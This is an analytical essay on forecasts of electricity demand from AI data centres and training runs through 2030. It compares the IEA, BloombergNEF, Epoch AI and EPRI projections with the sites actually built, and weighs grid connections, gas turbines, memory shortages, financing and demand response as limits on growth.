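The gap is wider in forecasts for later years. *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, projects 2,354 TWh worldwide in 2035, almost double the IEA's Base Case for that year and well above its Lift-Off Case. BloombergNEF has also raised its US forecast from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December and 194 GW in July 2026, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026). The 194 GW must be capacity or peak demand, because a constant 194 GW would be about 40% of present US generation and could match the 20% in the title only if total generation doubled. A forecast that rises 83% in seven months is weak evidence for any particular number, though every revision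 has been upward.

### The Epoch AI and EPRI forecast for 2030

Epoch AI and EPRI forecast the largest training run with a short formula:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

They assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year, and that training runs would get 10% to 20% longer each year. They sampled repeatedly from these ranges and from the uncertainty in compute growth, and got a central estimate of 2.6-fold growth a year in power, with an 80% range of 2.2 to 2.9. The largest runs of early 2025 needed roughly 100 MW, so at those rates the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

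Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 6 GW is near the bottom of this range, largely because it assumed that training runs would become three times longer by 2030. In the new paper they become only 1.6 to 2.5 times longer, because a developer whose run takes most of a year risks losing to a rival who starts later with better chips. The authors warn that slower growth in run length might slow the growth of compute instead of raising power demand, and they consider the upper end of the range less likely. They did not model whether anyone could supply the power.

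For AI as a whole, they started from the IEA's estimate for AI servers in 2024, an average draw of 7 GW, which corresponds to about 10 GW of capacity at 70% utilisation. They then applied several growth rates.

| Basis for growth after 2025 | AI capacity worldwide, 2030 | Use at 60% load factor | Use at 80% load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment grows 5% a year | 60 GW | 315 TWh | 420 TWh |
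| AI investment grows 40% a year | 100 GW | 525 TWh | 700 TWh |
| Installed chips keep to their recent trend | 120 GW | 630 TWh | 840 TWh |
| Chip production grows 70% a year | 140 GW | 735 TWh | 980 TWh |

The 70% in the last row is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of how fast chip factories could expand. RAND, an American policy research organisation, used the same rate in its January 2025 projection of AI's power demand. Even if factories can expand that fast, there may not be buyers for the chips. The 100 GW in the second row looks low, since the yearly purchases behind it add up to about 120 GW or more.

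Epoch AI and EPRI list the IEA's forecast beside these as 60 GW worldwide, which makes it look much lower than theirs. They don't show the calculation, but dividing the IEA's 530 TWh of growth by the hours in a year gives an average draw of 60 GW. The IEA's own figure for the growth in capacity is 129 GW, for data centres of all kinds.

### Does 100 GW contradict the IEA?

The better comparison is with the 465 TWh that Spencer and Singh project for AI-focused data centres in 2030. At a load factor of 60%, 100 GW would use 13% more than that, and at 80% about 50% more. Operators keep AI hardware busy because it is expensive, so the load factor is probably above the 48% that the IEA projects for data centres in general. At the 70% that Epoch AI and EPRI assume, 100 GW would use about a third more than the projection by Spencer and Singh.

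Timing could account for most of this. If capacity grows by 60% a year and reaches 100 GW only in December 2030, it averages about 80 GW over that year and uses about 490 TWh at a 70% load factor. Some AI chips also sit in data centres that the IEA does not class as AI-focused. A forecast of 100 GW is therefore compatible with the IEA's, but a forecast of 140 GW is not, because at an 80% load factor AI alone would use more electricity than the IEA expects for all data centres.

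Under the IEA's lower figure, the largest training run could still reach the lower part of the 4 to 16 GW range, including the original 6 GW, but not the top. The IEA's 465 TWh corresponds to between 66 and 88 GW of AI capacity. If half of that is in the United States, as Epoch AI and EPRI assume, and one company holds a third of the US half and gives 80% of its share to a single run, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, the run could have 9 to 12 GW.

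### How much of AI's power goes to training?

This calculation depends on how much capacity developers keep for training. Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly equal split between training, experiments and inference is based on little evidence. According to a press report that Epoch AI and EPRI cite, OpenAI expected its computing costs in 2024 to be $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. In a 2022 paper, inference accounted for 60% of Google's machine learning energy and training for 40%. Facebook's split, also published in 2022, was 70% inference, 20% training and 10% experiments.

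Spencer and Singh conclude that the balance has since shifted decisively to inference. Analysts at S&P Global, also writing in 2026, say that training workloads account for most new data centre capacity. Both could be right, because a company may build a site for training and switch it to inference when the next one opens. Training could then account for most new capacity even while inference uses most of the electricity.

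If training uses a third of the IEA's 465 TWh, that is 155 TWh. Epoch AI and EPRI cite a forecast that all training in 2030 will use about five times as much computation as the largest run. That would leave about 31 TWh for the largest run, slightly more than the 30 TWh or so needed for Epoch AI's run of 2e29 FLOP. If training's share were 20%, as at Facebook, the largest run would have about 19 TWh and would need to be about 40% smaller. Training compute is growing fourfold a year, so a cut of that size would set developers back by about four months.

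## What limited the build-out by 2026: grid connections, turbines, memory chips or money

The IEA's follow-up report, by Spencer and Singh, puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at about 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. World electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50%.

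Demand has to grow by about 14% a year, a little slower than in 2025, to reach the 950 TWh that the IEA still projects for 2030. The Base Case implies a much sharper slowdown for AI-focused data centres. Their electricity use triples between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. If it kept growing by 50% a year, it would pass the IEA's 2030 figure of 465 TWh in 2028.

In the Base Case, yearly shipments of AI chips grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, as the IT industry expects. Spencer and Singh acknowledge that booming investment and longer project lists seem to justify a higher figure, but they think physical shortages and nervous investors offset these factors. The shortages also limit how large a boom could be, so the Lift-Off Case is now closer to the Base Case in the near term. After 2030, new factories and power lines should ease the shortages, and demand could then grow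 faster than the IEA expects. One reason is the spread of AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query.

### Comparing the shortages

A data centre takes one to two years to build, but much of what it needs takes longer to obtain. The table shows the waiting times that Spencer and Singh report, along with a rough measure of how much can be built despite each shortage.

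| Constraint | How long it lasts | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 2–3 years for delivery | no total given |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years for delivery | 50–60 GW a year, for all customers worldwide |
| Grid connections | 5–10 years in many places | depends on the location |
| High-bandwidth memory | until at least late 2027 | about 25 GW of AI servers a year |
| Money | depends on investors | $715 billion in 2026, or roughly 14–18 GW |

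Memory became scarce in the second half of 2025. The leading AI systems of 2023 had less than 150 gigabytes of memory each, and those of 2027 will have more than 1,000. High-bandwidth memory also takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to start production. The shortage affects every developer who wants AI servers, unlike a grid queue in Virginia, which doesn't hold up a site in Louisiana.

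Even so, the limit of 25 GW a year is fairly loose. At a load factor of 70%, two years of servers at that rate would use about 300 TWh a year before cooling. The Base Case adds only about 310 TWh for AI-focused data centres by 2030, so if developers bought all the servers that memory supply allows, they would use up nearly the whole increase by the end of 2027. If the Base Case is right, something other than memory supply must slow them down.

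Money may have limited the build-out. Spencer and Singh put the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computing equipment, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so building 25 GW a year would cost at least $1 trillion. The leading cloud companies and their newer rivals planned to invest $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than the year before. At those prices, that would buy 14 to 18 GW. The comparison is rough, because other companies also build data centres and some of the $715 billion goes to other things. The companies may also have set their budgets according to the hardware and power they expected to get.

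Further growth increasingly depends on borrowing. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025, and Spencer and Singh expected investment in 2026 to use almost all the cash that the largest companies generate. Share prices of the newer cloud companies rose steeply until October 2025 and then lost nearly all their gains. But an August 2026 analysis of Anthropic's expansion, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier AI.

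### Why the Texas queue misleads

Lists of planned projects make the power shortage look far worse than these figures do. In Texas, companies apply to connect large new loads to ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. In December 2024 ERCOT had 63 GW of requests, about three-quarters of them for data centres. By April 2025 it had 130 GW, and by January 2026 more than 230 GW. The most power Texas has ever used at one time is 85 GW.

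The requests in this one state exceed the 226 GW the IEA projected for all the world's data centres in 2030. If data centres still make up three-quarters of the queue, building them all as AI sites would cost $7 trillion to $9 trillion, more than the $3.9 trillion that Spencer and Singh expect the whole world to invest in data centres between 2026 and 2030. Many of the requests must be speculative or duplicates, as Koomey had warned.

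ERCOT expects to have too little power to meet demand in summer 2028, and PJM, the largest US grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to cover its projected demand, as Works in Progress reported. Both shortfalls depend on how much of the expected demand materializes. Grid operators have begun asking for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which should make the queues a better guide to future demand.

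### Checking the 2024 forecasts against what was built

Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest training cluster of 2026 would need 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated that the largest site in November, Amazon's New Carlisle, built for Anthropic, had about 1,037 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With cooling and other overhead, New Carlisle would need about 1.2 GW at its peak.

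In mid-2025, Aschenbrenner's forecast seemed to be behind schedule. His trend implied that the largest cluster would by then have about 300,000 H100-equivalents and draw 300 MW, but the largest that companies had acknowledged had 100,000 to 150,000 and drew around 150 MW. Later data from Epoch AI show that the New Carlisle data center reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, which closes much of that gap.

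Total AI demand looked closer to Aschenbrenner's schedule at the time, but only if one counted 7 to 9 GW of supply that companies had contracted for but not yet received. That supply no longer needs to be counted. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data centre capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. At a 70% load factor, those sites would draw 21 GW, close to the 24 GW his forecast implies for 2026.

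The next table compares his forecast for the largest cluster with Epoch AI's figures for the largest sites. The 2027 forecast is interpolated, and the chip counts from 2026 onwards are Epoch AI's June 2026 projections.

| Year | Forecast | Most H100-equivalents on one site | Most IT power on one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000; 0.1 GW | 100,000 (Colossus 1) | not given |
| 2026 | 1 million; 1 GW | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 1.0 GW (New Carlisle) |
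| 2027 | 3.2 million; 3.2 GW | 3.5 million (QTS Cedar Rapids) | at least 1.5 GW (Colossus 2) |
| 2028 | 10 million; 10 GW | 3.7 million (Meta Hyperion) | 2.3 GW (Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin) |

Aschenbrenner's chip count has held up better than his power figure. He projected tenfold growth every two years, or a doubling about every seven months. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity on one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled only every ten. These rates imply that computation per watt improved by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI measures for AI hardware. Meta's Hyperion site should need about 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling, less than half of Aschenbrenner's 1 kW.

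The sites planned for 2028 fall well short of 10 GW. Fairwater Wisconsin would need about 2.7 GW including overhead. Even the ten-month trend would give only about 3.6 GW of IT power by the second quarter of 2028, when Microsoft finishes the site, and would not reach 10 GW until the second half of 2029. However, Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has begun, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a developer could still start a bigger one in time for late 2028.

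None of these figures is the power of a single training run. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and any site can run many jobs at once. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that final training runs take less than a quarter of research computing at the three developers for which Epoch AI has estimates, one of them OpenAI. But a developer can link several sites for one run. OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 GW across its US sites by 2029, nearly the size of Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster, though OpenAI will need much of that power for other work.

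### The case that electricity is the tightest limit

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers electricity the most binding constraint on American computing. Its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that developers care most about "speed-to-power", how long a site must wait for electricity, and much less about the price of electricity. CSIS adds that large cloud companies could not power the chips they already owned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that this was true of Microsoft, according to the World Economic Forum (2026).

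CSIS traces the shortage to the kind of power plants the US built. Generating capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, but much of the new capacity was wind and solar, and coal plants closed. To plan for peak demand, PJM counts nuclear plants at 95% of their capacity, coal at 84%, gas at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. When CSIS applied these percentages to the whole country, it found that dependable capacity had stagnated since 2010 and might have fallen. It concluded that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so each gigawatt of new data centres needs a gigawatt of new dependable supply in the same region.

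CSIS is less convincing on demand. It says that over 80 GW of data centres under development could use more than 800 TWh a year, but 80 GW running without pause for a year uses 701 TWh. To reach 800 TWh, the 80 GW would have to exclude cooling, and the computers would have to run at nearly full power all year. At the IEA's projected load factor of 48%, 80 GW would use about 340 TWh.

CSIS also wrote before the memory shortage, when chips were easier to get than they were by early 2026. It notes that training sites were already moving to states with faster connections, such as Louisiana and Mississippi, so the waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia are a poor guide to how long training clusters wait. Idle chips are better evidence, since they show that at least one large company ran out of powered sites before it ran out of hardware.

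### Can developers pay their way out?

Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, expects the United States to meet the demand. Electricity costs little compared with the hardware, so companies that can afford chips can probably afford power, even at a high price. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. A December 2025 Epoch AI essay had already argued that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think".

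Spencer and Singh's study of on-site gas plants puts the availability of gas turbines at only 85% to 95%, because they break down and need maintenance. Data centres usually aim for 99.999% or better, so supplying 1 GW that reliably without the grid takes 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. At 85% availability, the electricity costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in Texas or Louisiana.

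The extra cost of on-site power is bearable. A 1 GW site running at 70% of its capacity uses about 6.1 TWh a year. At $200 instead of $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs about $0.9 billion more. The site itself costs $40 billion to $50 billion, or $8 billion to $10 billion a year if the owner writes it off over five years. On-site power therefore adds around a tenth to the annual cost, much less than the owner would lose by leaving the chips idle for a year.

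The overbuild matters more because turbines are scarce. American customers ordered about 54 GW of them in 2025, but only around a tenth of that was meant to power data centres directly. A 6 GW training run, the size Epoch AI forecast for 2030, would need 8 to 10 GW of turbines if it relied on them alone, or between one and two years of data centre orders at the 2025 rate. One rich developer might manage it, but turbines ordered in 2026 would arrive around 2031. To get them sooner, the developer would have to rent units or buy someone else's place in the queue.

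For the industry as a whole, Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, enough for 9 to 20 GW of demand. In the United States, on-site gas would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity. They doubt that building a gas plant is always faster than waiting for a grid connection. Satellite images of 63 planned plants, totalling 50 GW, show that builders had not broken ground on 75% of the capacity by February 2026, down from nearly 90% a year earlier. About 5% was complete or nearly so. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) nevertheless found in September that developers of the largest proposed sites still planned to do without the grid entirely.

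Training could require less overbuilding. A developer willing to slow a run whenever a turbine fails could install exactly 1 GW and still have 850 to 950 MW on average. But training also makes the engineering harder, because thousands of chips start and stop together. Spencer and Singh cite a block of training computers whose demand rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A fast-starting gas turbine can change its output by only about half its capacity in a minute, so the site needs batteries or similar equipment to cover the gap.

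Solar power is quick to build but needs a lot of backup. PJM counts only 13% of solar capacity as dependable, so 1 GW of dependable supply takes nearly 8 GW of panels. Ostrovsky points out that today's batteries run down after a few hours.

### Using less power at peak hours

The IEA's 2025 report had already estimated that the US system could take up to 70 GW of new data centres if they cut back at times of stress. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* (2025) cites a Duke University study that put the figure at roughly 100 GW, with no new power plants or lines. The data centres would give up 0.5% of their annual electricity by reducing their draw by 25% on average for about two hours at a time, for fewer than 200 hours a year. Ostrovsky gives 76 GW for a cut of 0.25%. Varun Sivaram, who wrote the CFR article, also runs a company that sells software for making such cuts.

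For a developer, this would be much cheaper than on-site gas. With the same five-year write-off, losing 0.5% of a 1 GW site's output costs $40 million to $50 million a year. A 100-day training run would lose about half a day. Power companies have started to offer such terms. Fortune (2026) reported in September that data centres may have to wait years for full service or accept connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

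The 100 GW is an upper limit on what this could achieve. The study measured spare capacity across whole regional grids, and a particular site may still need a new line or substation. Some data centres also can't cut back easily. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, SEAB, which advises the US energy secretary, thought that operators could relieve stressed grids by moving some inference between regions, but that the country would still need new dependable supply.

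The spare capacity is also scattered across the country, but a 5 GW campus needs all its power in one place. A developer could use more of that capacity by splitting a training run among many smaller sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.
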